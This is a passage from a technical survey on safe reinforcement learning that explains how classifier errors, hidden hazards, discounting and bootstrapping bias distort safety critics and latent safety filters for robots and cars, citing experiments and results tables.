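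False alarms spread in the same way when the agent cannot avoid them. If the classifier mistakes a shadow across the road for a wall, the critic assigns a negative value to a car that cannot steer wherever it cannot stop before the shadow. If the car can steer around the shadow, the maximum over actions selects that path, so fewer states get a negative value.

In a random system, the lowest margin differs from run to run. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of reachability for such systems that gives the probability that a policy will reach a violation. A classifier's false alarms add up in this version as they do in SQRL's critic.

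### When bootstrapping repairs a missed hazard

A critic can make up for some of the classifier's misses if the failure lasts longer than one step. Suppose a car stays against the wall for three recorded steps and the classifier misses each one independently with probability 0.2. It misses all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the classifier catches only the third, a failure-probability critic still learns that the approach ends in failure, but at γ = 0.99 its value is 2% too low because the label comes two steps late. The worst-case backup registers the failure if any one of the three margins is negative. A summed-cost critic can't make up for misses this way, because each one removes a unit of cost from the sum.

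A classifier used alone as a filter gains nothing from the later labels, because the car has already crashed by then. A critic can use them in training, because bootstrapping carries their effect back to states before the crash. This requires recording past the first failure state. If the run ends there, there is only one label, and the probability of a miss is still 0.2.

The repair also requires the misses to be independent, but successive camera frames are nearly identical. If the classifier misses glass walls because its training examples contained none, it misses them in all three frames, and the critic learns the full error. If half of the 20% miss rate comes from such a blind spot and the other half is random, the probability of missing all three frames is 10.1%, compared with 0.8% if all misses were independent.

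The repair also makes false alarms more likely to matter, because a single danger label, correct or not, can mark a stretch as a failure.

### Latent safety filters

Experiments with latent safety filters test this combination of classifier and critic on robots that see through cameras. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the method for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write as a formula, such as a spill. It has three learned parts:

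- A world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
- A classifier takes the latent state and gives a positive output for safe images and a negative one for failures. Its output is the margin.
- A critic learns from runs simulated in the world model, using the discounted worst-case backup. A safety policy learns to choose the actions with the highest value.

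The filter switches to the safety policy when the critic's value for the predicted result of a proposed action is at or below a threshold. In theory the threshold could be 0, but the team used 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

Their first test used a simulated car moving at constant speed that had to steer around a round obstacle. A numerical method could compute the correct value for every state, so the team could check the critic directly. The image-based critic's F1 score was 0.984, against 0.987 for a critic given the car's exact position, the true margin and the true equations of motion. The image-based critic wrongly scored 0.3% of all states as safe, or about 1.4% of the unsafe states. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where a perfect controller could. The simulator supplied correct labels for training the classifier, and the images showed everything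 relevant, so the classifier had few errors to pass on to the critic.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded run the red blocks fell, and the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they were lying flat. Although the critic had learned from the classifier's output, its value turned negative at step 14, warning of the failure as the blocks began to tip.

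The team also compared two backups on the block task. They trained a failure-probability critic, using SQRL's formula, on the same world model and classifier. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each method.

| Filter | Block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Task not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure-probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
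| Worst-case critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% toppled is only four runs and could be chance, but the jump from 4% to 70% unfinished is much too large for that. One would expect this jump if false alarms had raised the value of safe states to between 0.05 and 0.1. At γ = 0.99, a false alarm on about one step in 1,900 is enough to reach 0.05. However, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy did not measure the false-alarm rate along these runs, and errors in the critic's training could have had the same effect.

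The hardware test used a robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The team trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which showed spills, and labelled the spills by hand. They then trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end, which often emptied it. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a 63.6% reduction. Three of those four runs lost a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. Skittles are a favourable case for repair because spilled sweets stay on the table, which gives the classifier many frames to detect them.

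Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, used the classifier's output as the margin only where the simulator gave yes-or-no labels, as in a task where a humanoid robot's hand must not touch a bowl. Where the simulator could provide the true distance to an obstacle, they used that distance instead. They judged their classifiers partly by how closely the output followed the true distance, which matters for the critic and which accuracy alone cannot measure.

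### Correct labels with uninformative margins

Even a perfect classifier can give a critic a poor margin. If the margin is the true distance to the wall and there is no discounting, the value for the car at 20 m/s is the gap left after full braking, which is 20 m if it starts braking 60 m away and 1 m if it starts 41 m away. If the margin is instead a perfect classifier's output of +1 or −1, the value is +1 at both distances and −1 at 39 m. The sign is correct everywhere, but the value doesn't show that the car at 41 m is about to run out of room to stop.

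A filter that simply switches to a safety policy can work with the sign alone. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a gentler filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible. It searches for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α (V(z) − ε)

where *z* is the latent state, V(z) is the value of the safest action, ε is a small threshold, and α, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the margin of safety may shrink. With ε = 0.05, α = 0.85 and V(z) = 0.45, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.39. A function that supports this kind of gradual limit is called a control barrier function. If the value stays close to 1 until just before a crash, nearly every action passes the test, and the filter acts only at the last moment.

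The team proved a bound on how steeply the value can change from one state to a nearby one. If L_m is the steepest rate of change of the margin, the steepest rate for the discounted worst-case value is at most

L_m × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

Here L_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two nearby states, and the proof requires γL_f to be below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, the value is no steeper than the margin. With L_f = 1.005, it can be about twice as steep. The condition is strict, and the bound does not apply to the braking car, whose L_f is about 1.05 when measured in metres and metres per second. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may also fail for learned latent states. The bound shows that a smooth margin produces a smooth value when the condition holds, but not that a steep margin must produce a steep value, so the case against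 plain classifiers rests on the experiments.

Jumps in the margin can be reduced without extra labels by using a training loss that raises the classifier's average output for safe images, lowers it for failures and penalises steep changes between the two. In a simulated car task, this loss reduced the largest one-step jump from 1.2 to 0.17, while the classifier's F1 score barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.991. The F1 score was therefore almost no help in predicting which classifier would make the better margin.

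On the car, the gentler filter changed the steering 45% less than a switching filter that used the same smooth critic. It changed the steering about 27% less than a switching filter that used the plain classifier, which was less intrusive than the one with the smooth critic. The hardware test again used the bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Classifier margin | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
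|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Smooth | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | Plain | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | Smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented all spills, but the smooth margin raised task success from 38% to 80% because the filter could often steer the robot towards a safe grasp. With the plain classifier, the filter instead stopped the robot from lifting the bag, and the share of trials in which it did this equaled the share in which the unfiltered robot would have spilled the bag.

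### Shifting the threshold after training

Some classifier errors are the same everywhere, as when a cut-off that is too lenient makes every margin too high by δ. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved in *AnySafe* that such an error shifts the worst-case critic's value by exactly δ. If every margin falls by δ, both terms inside the minimum fall by δ, and so does the weighted average, so the value falls by δ. Engineers can therefore correct a uniform error by moving the filter's threshold, without retraining the critic. In a summed-cost critic, lowering every cost by δ lowers the value by δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99.

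The team used this result to build a filter whose safety constraint is a user-supplied image of the situation to avoid. The margin measures how different the current scene is from that image. The team set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to pick a cut-off so that a new failure escapes detection with at most a chosen probability. Moving the threshold worked as intended on a simulated car with a single critic. With thresholds calibrated for forbidden zones of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m around a point, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

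Agrawal and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the critic. They set the permitted miss rate for the similarity measure to 0.5%, yet the critic scored between 8% and 15% of the truly unsafe states as safe. Errors in training and in the world model could explain some of this gap. Failure states that the classifier misses could also contribute, because each one can cause the critic to miss many doomed states that lead to it.

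A single shift also cannot correct an error that differs from place to place. If the classifier gives a glass wall 0.90 and open road 0.95, a threshold of 0.92 separates them, but no threshold does if it gives both 0.95. In a hardware test, the team compared their filter with three others, each with a classifier for one forbidden region of a table. When they chose a new region between two of those regions, none of the three filters detected a sweep through it, because no classifier had marked it as a failure.

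### Hazards the sensors cannot see

More labels and a better network cannot help if the danger is not visible in the images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot cannot tell whether a failure is happening now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot foresee it.

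One experiment on the estimation gap used a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The colour camera showed melting but not temperature. A simple classifier on the camera's latent state was 87% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, was only 63%. The team estimated that the colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty about the label, while an infrared image removed 80%.

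The filter that used only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the one that also used infrared lifted it every time. On average, the colour-only filter intervened at a lower temperature than the other, so late warnings alone do not explain the failures. After it intervened, its safety policy left the pan on the hotplate. In one run that the team examined, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating. If the margins are wrong for the safe action as well as the dangerous one, the maximum over actions gives the policy no reason to choose the safe one.

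Kim and colleagues then kept the colour camera as the only input but trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images too. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not estimate the temperature well and intervened earlier than necessary.

To test the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The classifier recognised spilled rice almost perfectly from camera images. But with only the camera, the world model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it did so for only one such movement. The controller simulated the next 16 steps and used the highest failure probability among them, rather than a bootstrapped critic. An exact critic would have the same difficulty with only the camera, because it must give the same value to identical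 images of a full and an empty bottle.

The team then calibrated both controllers to let through at most about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, each let the robot spill in 14%. With an empty bottle, the camera-only controller allowed the harmless pouring movement in 18% of trials, and the controller with touch allowed it in 60%. Calibration reduced missed hazards to about the target rate, but the camera-only controller also blocked most safe movements.

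### Hazards the encoder discards

A hazard visible in the image can also be lost when the encoder, the part of the world model that compresses the image, produces the latent state. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter that relies on the latent state can report "safe" forever while the real system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. In its example, the latent state records one quantity and omits another that grows by itself, never affects the first and makes the system less safe as it grows. A safe run and an unsafe run can then have identical latent states and actions at every step, so no alarm that uses only these can tell the runs apart, whatever its design or memory. Checking the world model's accuracy doesn't help, because its prediction error is zero throughout.

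In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track 4 m long. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed is enough for balancing, but the safety rule is that the cart must stay on the track. Two runs with different starting positions and speeds had identical latent states at every moment, yet one cart ran off one end after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds.

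The impossibility result requires that the latent state contain no information about the omitted quantity, and that both the quantity and the harm it causes grow without limit. If the quantity stabilizes on its own, or the harm is bounded, a fixed extra margin is enough. That margin is the largest possible difference in safety between states that share the same latent state.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian estimated this difference for 30 cart encoders with ordinary training and 30 that also had to preserve the cart's position. On a scale where the centre of the track is 1 and its edge is 0, the median difference was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for the position-preserving ones. Prediction error was, if anything, slightly higher for the position-preserving encoders. With the margins for both kinds of error subtracted, the filter could still classify a region as safe for 29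 of the 30 position-preserving encoders, but for none of the 29 usable ordinary ones.

Computing that difference requires the true state, which a robot in the field does not have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only recorded actions labeled by outcome. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells and defines the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If a cell holds 90 safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 91 to block the unsafe one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe recorded actions that such a filter must refuse to block every recorded unsafe action.

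The team tested the measure on a ball that a planner pushes through a maze, where a randomly placed block appears only in the camera image. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards, so the labels covered more than the immediate moment. The team compared three ways to use the labels and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

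| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2% target overall but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The calibration guarantee is an average over all hazards, and most of them involved walls, which the world model represented well. To confirm that the encoder had left out the block, the team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. The first filter gave the same answer for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The filter with the separate encoder was right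 about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

Neither a better classifier nor a critic could have fixed this from the same latent state, because both receive the same numbers for the two scenes. The overlap predicts a trained filter's behavior less exactly. The first filter refused 30% of safe actions instead of the predicted 96%, because its classifier can distinguish states within a cell and the team allowed it to miss some hazards. The overlap also depends on the number of latent cells. With twice as many, the first design's overlap fell to about 0.85 and the third's to 0.37, so only values from the same grouping are comparable.

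With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended against a wall fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters allowed wall contact in at most 1% of runs, largely because they stopped the ball so often that it rarely got far. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover only information in the observation, so it would not have helped the robot with the opaque bottle.

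## Errors that bootstrapping adds

Even if every failure label is correct and the critic's inputs contain all the relevant information, the critic can still be wrong. Outside failure states, its training targets are its own discounted predictions, so an error at one state enters the target for the state before it.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the agent chooses among ten equally risky actions, and the critic's risk estimate for each is correct on average but has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates is then 0.077 too low on average, because it usually belongs to an action whose noise was negative. An agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk therefore takes more risk on average than the critic predicts.

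Estimation errors can make a safety filter fail. If ten available actions each have a true risk of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, the filter should block all of them, but there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate falls below 0.1.

The error grows when the minimum is part of the backup. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the lowest estimated cost at the next step, so its cost critic uses the target c + γ min Q(s′,a′). Each minimum adds to the error already in the next state's estimate. With γ = 0.99 and ten such actions at every step, a summed-cost critic ends up 7.6 too low, which is enough to hide seven collisions. A failure probability cannot fall below 0, which limits the error, but an action with an estimate of 0 passes any filter.

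Worst-case critics have the same problem with the sign reversed. Their values rise with safety, so the agent takes the maximum, and noise makes states look safer than they are. Errors in the margin do not accumulate in this backup, but noise in the critic does. With margins of +1 and −1 and no discounting, noise of the same size raises the value of a doomed state by 0.077 for each step of distance from the crash, so thirteen steps before the crash the value has risen from −1 to about 0.

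Reward critics overestimate reward for the same reason, but this does less harm. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent still picks the best action. But constrained agents compare cost estimates with a fixed limit, so uniformly low estimates can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

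### Measuring the gap in constrained agents

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for underestimated costs in two standard algorithms. CPO restricts how far the policy can change in one update, and PID Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight with a feedback rule from control engineering. When the cost is over the limit, both algorithms change the policy in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate, which favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

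The team compared the critic's estimates during training with the true cost, calculated as the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low for both algorithms. The paper shows the size of the gap only in graphs. Each comparison could take a million steps, a tenth of the training run, so engineers could hardly repeat it on a physical robot.

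The comparison doesn't show that noise caused the gap, because a critic whose values start near zero will also underestimate costs in dangerous regions until it has learned about them. The paper's appendix makes a similar point about random starting values. Either way, the agent gets high rewards and low predicted costs in the places where it should be most careful.

Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises the critic's targets near known danger. After each batch of runs, the algorithm stores the states that had a cost. For every new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates how close each one is:

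closeness = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

This is 1 for an identical state, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.001 at a distance of 1. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of the ten values, which the algorithm then rescales. With c_I as the extra cost and β as its weight, the critic's target becomes

c + β c_I + γ Q(s′,a′)

The weight rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost recorded in the current policy's runs and falls when the estimate is above it. The weight also shrinks over time, so that the extra cost disappears as the critic becomes accurate. MICE therefore checks the bootstrapped estimate against recorded outcomes, which involve no bootstrapping. Its memory holds only states from the previous policy's runs, unlike the permanent danger collection of Lipton and colleagues.

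Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running robots with a speed limit. They set the cost limit at 25 and trained each method six times. MICE broke the constraint much less often than the competing methods and earned similar or higher reward. With MICE, the running robots stayed within the limit throughout training, and the gap between estimated and true cost shrank to nearly zero.

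Simpler corrections worked less well. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising every estimate further does not always make an agent safer. The team also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, the reverse of a common remedy for overestimated rewards. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the two networks' errors were correlated.

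MICE needs correct labels to choose which states to store, and in these experiments the simulator supplied them. The team suggests that with noisy labels, the memory could instead store states whose expected future cost is above a threshold. If the critic estimated that cost, its underestimates would keep some of the most dangerous states out of the memory.

### Discounting and late warnings

Even without noise, discounting shrinks the value of a distant crash. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, if the car holds its speed, a filter first flags it 15 steps from the wall, where the value is 0.9^15, or 0.206. The car is then 30 m away but needs 40 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at 10 m/s. If noise also makes the critic's values 0.077 too low, the filter doesn't flag the car until it is 24 m away, and the car hits the wall at 12.6 m/s.

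Lowering the threshold to 0.12 would trigger the warning earlier, at 40 m. The filter would then also block an action with a 14% chance of immediate failure, a risk that an engineer who chose a threshold of 0.2 was willing to accept.

Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the filter flag the car too early. At a threshold of 0.2, it flags the car 160 steps (320 m) from the wall, which is eight times the car's stopping distance. A high discount factor also lets the critic's own errors build up over more steps, as it does with a classifier's errors.

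### Errors that grow with the horizon

The best evidence that such errors build up in practice comes from reward critics. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that works like a combination lock. The agent passes through a fixed sequence of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the end.

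The team trained two versions of the same algorithm on recorded data that covered the whole lock. One used one-step backups. The other added up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before using the critic's prediction, so information from the end of the longest lock took 64 backups to reach the start instead of 4,096. Both had the same correct solution to learn. The one-step version's success fell faster as the lock got longer, and its values were much further from the true ones. The error grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates of the critic's delayed copy helped little or not at all.

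Park and colleagues found the same pattern on four hard simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and the strongest still failed to do so with a network of 591 million parameters. Switching that method from one-step to multi-step targets, without changing the network, substantially improved results on many tasks.

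The robot tasks and the lock take far more steps than the 20 to 40 that the car needs to look ahead, so the effect on a safety critic is probably smaller, but the mechanism is the same. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) attributes the build-up of error to inaccurate value estimates in the bootstrapped target, which a safety critic also uses, and describes multi-step targets as a common remedy. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still describes compounding bias as one of the main problems that current methods try to solve.

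For a critic that predicts failure probability, the multi-step target is γ^j if the recorded run fails *j* steps later, with *j* no greater than *n*. Otherwise, the target is γ^n times the critic's prediction for the state reached after *n* steps. This combines a label for "failure within *n* steps" with the critic's estimate of later failure. With *n* = 20, a recorded crash affects the prediction for the state 40 m from the wall in a single update.

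A 20-step target, however, depends on what the recorded driver did over those steps. If the driver held its speed, the state at 40 m gets the value of a crash even when the current policy would have braked. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches.

Leaving out the critic at the end of the window would remove bootstrapping, but it creates a larger problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task in which a greedy action gives an immediate reward but the decisive consequences come after the window ends. A learner that counts only the rewards inside the window prefers the greedy action, and its loss can be arbitrarily large. More data would not help, because the learner's objective leaves out the later consequences. The fixed-window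 labels described earlier have the same fault.

### Actions and policies missing from the data

The backup also needs a prediction for the next action, *a′*, which the current policy chooses and which may not appear in the recorded data. At 42 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car can hold its speed for one more step and still just stop in time, but if it accelerates, it can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose the recorded cars all held their speed or braked at that point. The network still outputs a number for accelerating, and no label corrects it. If that number is 0, the policy may learn to accelerate there, and the backup passes the 0 on to earlier states.

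An agent that is still learning in its environment eventually corrects the mistake by crashing. An agent trained only on recordings cannot. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to imitate the recorded behaviour, and penalised the policy for departing from it. They proved that the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the recorded behaviour's cost by at most

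(c_max + γε) × √(2d) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the largest cost of a single step, *d* is the limit on the KL divergence between the policy and the recorded behaviour, and ε is another error term. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and *d* = 0.01, the bound is at least 1,414, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. With the same c_max and γ, the bound gives no information unless *d* is below 0.00005. It explains why staying close to the data helps, but it can't certify a useful policy.

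Even with complete data, the critic's values go out of date, because they belong to one policy and training keeps changing the policy. Suppose the car used to brake in time, so the value at 60 m is 0, and an update then makes it hold its speed. The first crash sets the value at the wall to 1. If the critic stores each state separately, each round of one-step backups moves that value back only one step, so the value at 60 m stays at 0 until the 30th round. A neural network may adjust faster because it generalises between similar states, but it can also generalise wrongly. CPO's restriction on each policy update reduces this lag but slows learning.

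### Why a small residual proves little

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a critic's residual, the difference between the two sides of the backup equation, is a poor measure of how accurate its values are. The residual is an obvious check because training tries to make it small and engineers can compute it from recorded data without extra runs.

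A critic can have a small average Bellman residual even when its values are wrong, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can nearly cancel. Suppose the critic's values are 0.5 too low along the whole approach to the wall. Both sides of the equation are then too low by nearly the same amount. With γ = 0.99, the residual is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 at every step except at the wall, where the label fixes the target at 1. The residual there is large, but it barely changes an average over thousands of small ones.

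Bootstrapping also lets infinitely many wrong value functions fit a limited data set. For example, a recording might show the car holding its speed from 60 m to 42 m and then end. If the critic gives the state at 42 m any value *v*, and gives each earlier state 0.99 times the next state's value, the residual is exactly zero at all nine steps. The correct value at 42 m is 0.81 for a driver who never brakes, but *v* = 0 fits the recording just as well. The undiscounted Hopper critic of Fontanari and colleagues had the same problem.

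Park and colleagues found that the one-step and 64-step versions had similar residuals in the combination-lock task, but the one-step version's true errors were much larger.

A low residual is even less reassuring when the critic has learned inside a world model, as *When World Models Lie* shows with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around obstacles. The team trained the world model on 1,500 runs and the critic on runs simulated inside that model. They then added a slippery zone, absent from the training runs, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

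One of the competing filters, ACoFi, tightens its threshold whenever the critic's safety value is higher than the critic's training target. The car entered the slippery zone at step 10, but ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps. The target was at least as high as the safety value because both came from a world model in which the road was not slippery. ACoFi therefore did not tighten its threshold, and the car crashed.

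Another filter, UNISafe, trains several copies of the predictor and treats states where they disagree as unsafe. Here their disagreement stayed low until the moment of the crash and was no higher inside the zone than outside it. The copies presumably shared an error because they had learned from the same kind of runs.

The team's own filter compares the world model's prediction with what the camera shows one step later, whereas the residual measures only the critic's consistency with itself. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The filter then used the lowest safety value among all the latent states within a certain distance of the next prediction, and it intervened early enough to steer the car away.

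### Deliberate overestimates

If a critic tends to underestimate danger, designers can push its estimates up. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this by adding a term to the usual squared error in training:

α × (average Q for recorded actions − average Q for the policy's own actions)

Minimizing this term raises the predicted risk of actions that the policy would take and lowers it for actions in the data. The two averages cancel when the policy acts as in the data, but the term raises the risk estimate when the policy chooses something new, such as accelerating at 42 m. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

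At each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest risk among those below a threshold. The threshold depends on recent failures:

ε = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last batch)

With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. If failures exceed the allowed rate, the threshold becomes negative, so no estimated probability can fall below it. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are noisy, that estimate is the most likely to be too low.

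Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, an arm pushing a block and a walking four-legged robot. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher reward. CPO and an ensemble critic also came close to zero failures, but much later.

Stricter limits reduced failures in every environment, but the reward also rose more slowly. Even with the allowed failure rate set to zero, quite a few failures occurred, which the team attributes to the critic's large errors early in training. A critic has to be trained on failures before it can predict them, even if its estimates are raised. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. The team also proved an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but like Guo's, it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)²,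 which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

Guo and colleagues instead used an upper confidence bound. They trained several cost critics and judged safety by the critics' average plus *k* standard deviations, which raises the estimate where the critics disagree. With five critics whose errors are independent, averaging alone reduces the error in the ten-action example from 0.077 to 0.034, and adding one standard deviation roughly cancels the rest. Both corrections are weaker if the critics' errors are correlated, as they partly were for the two networks in Gao's experiment.

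Guo's complete method was the only one of seven to stay within the cost limit on all four running tasks, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the best recorded run. Conservative Policy Q-Learning, which deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, stayed within the limit on three tasks, but its reward was only 0.08 on one of them and −1.01 on another. The comparison does not show how much the upper bound contributed, because Guo's method also kept the policy close to the data and balanced the reward and cost updates in a new way. Guo's team acknowledges that the bound narrows the range of policies the agent may use.

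### Caution only where the critic is uncertain

A critic that raises its cost estimates everywhere can leave the agent without useful guidance. The policy learns from how predicted cost changes between actions, and it can't learn which action is safer if they all look dangerous. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with the true slopes in a simulated car task with 20 hazards. The error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one, and 0.10 for the paper's own design, the Uncertain Safety Critic.

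Their critic adds the same kind of conservative term but weights it separately for each recorded step. The weight depends on how strongly the step's prediction responds to small changes in the network's parameters, compared with the rest of the batch. A strong response suggests that the data contain few similar examples to constrain the prediction. The weight also doubles when the predicted cost is above the batch average. Estimates therefore stay nearly accurate in safe regions with good data coverage.

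A second step tries to reduce the uncertainty itself by giving the most uncertain examples an artificial cost, which is an average of the costs of nearby examples, weighted toward the closest. This assumes that cost changes smoothly. A narrow hazard between two safe regions would get a low artificial cost, so the step could reduce the agent's caution near the hazard. Limiting how far each update can move the critic reduces this risk.

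The paper reports that the design reduces safety violations by about 40%, but this figure matches one task, CarButton1, in which a car must press the right one of several buttons without touching hazards. The average cost there was 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism and 6.02 with the new critic, a reduction of 37%. The shorter conference version, also called *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), confirms that this is the comparison. An ordinary critic did as well as the new one in that task, and a conservative critic did slightly better.

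The table shows training costs for CarButton1. It also shows the results of ten test runs, done after training, for CarButton1 and a harder version, CarButton2. The cost limit was 5 in both.

| Agent | Training cost, CarButton1 | Test cost, CarButton1 | Test runs completed, CarButton1 | Test cost, CarButton2 | Test runs completed, CarButton2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.50 | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
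| Ordinary critic | 5.96 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative critic | 5.57 | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.02 | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

The ordinary critic kept the car safe in testing largely by preventing it from doing its task. The new critic completed every run, but its cost was about three times the limit. With only ten runs per method and very uneven costs, the gaps between the conservative critic and the new one could be due to chance. Across the six training tasks, the new critic earned more reward than the ordinary one in five but had a lower cost in only three, and it met the cost limit in two. Its main advantage over the other critics was therefore higher reward and more completed tasks, rather than fewer violations.

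### Unfamiliar states and robots that stall

A cruder form of caution treats every unfamiliar state as a failure. UNISafe does this when its predictors disagree, so its critic learns to avoid those states as it would a collision. This can miss a hazard, as with the slippery road. In the robot tests of *When World Models Lie*, it also stopped the robot from working.

A simulated arm had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without toppling a vase. The team trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. They then disturbed the model, for example by giving it camera images up to four steps old or changing the length of the time step it assumed. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these disturbances, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar, and the safety policy repeatedly took over until the arm stalled.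 The team suggests that the arm's varied contacts with objects made the predictors disagree more often than in the car task.

Their own filter, which reacts to observed prediction errors, completed the task most often under the disturbances and failed much less often than ACoFi and the original latent safety filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy. It left more runs unfinished with the disturbances than without them, partly because the task policy was not trained to resume after an interruption. The team argues that an unfinished run is less harmful than an irreversible failure such as toppling a vase, because a halted arm can try again.

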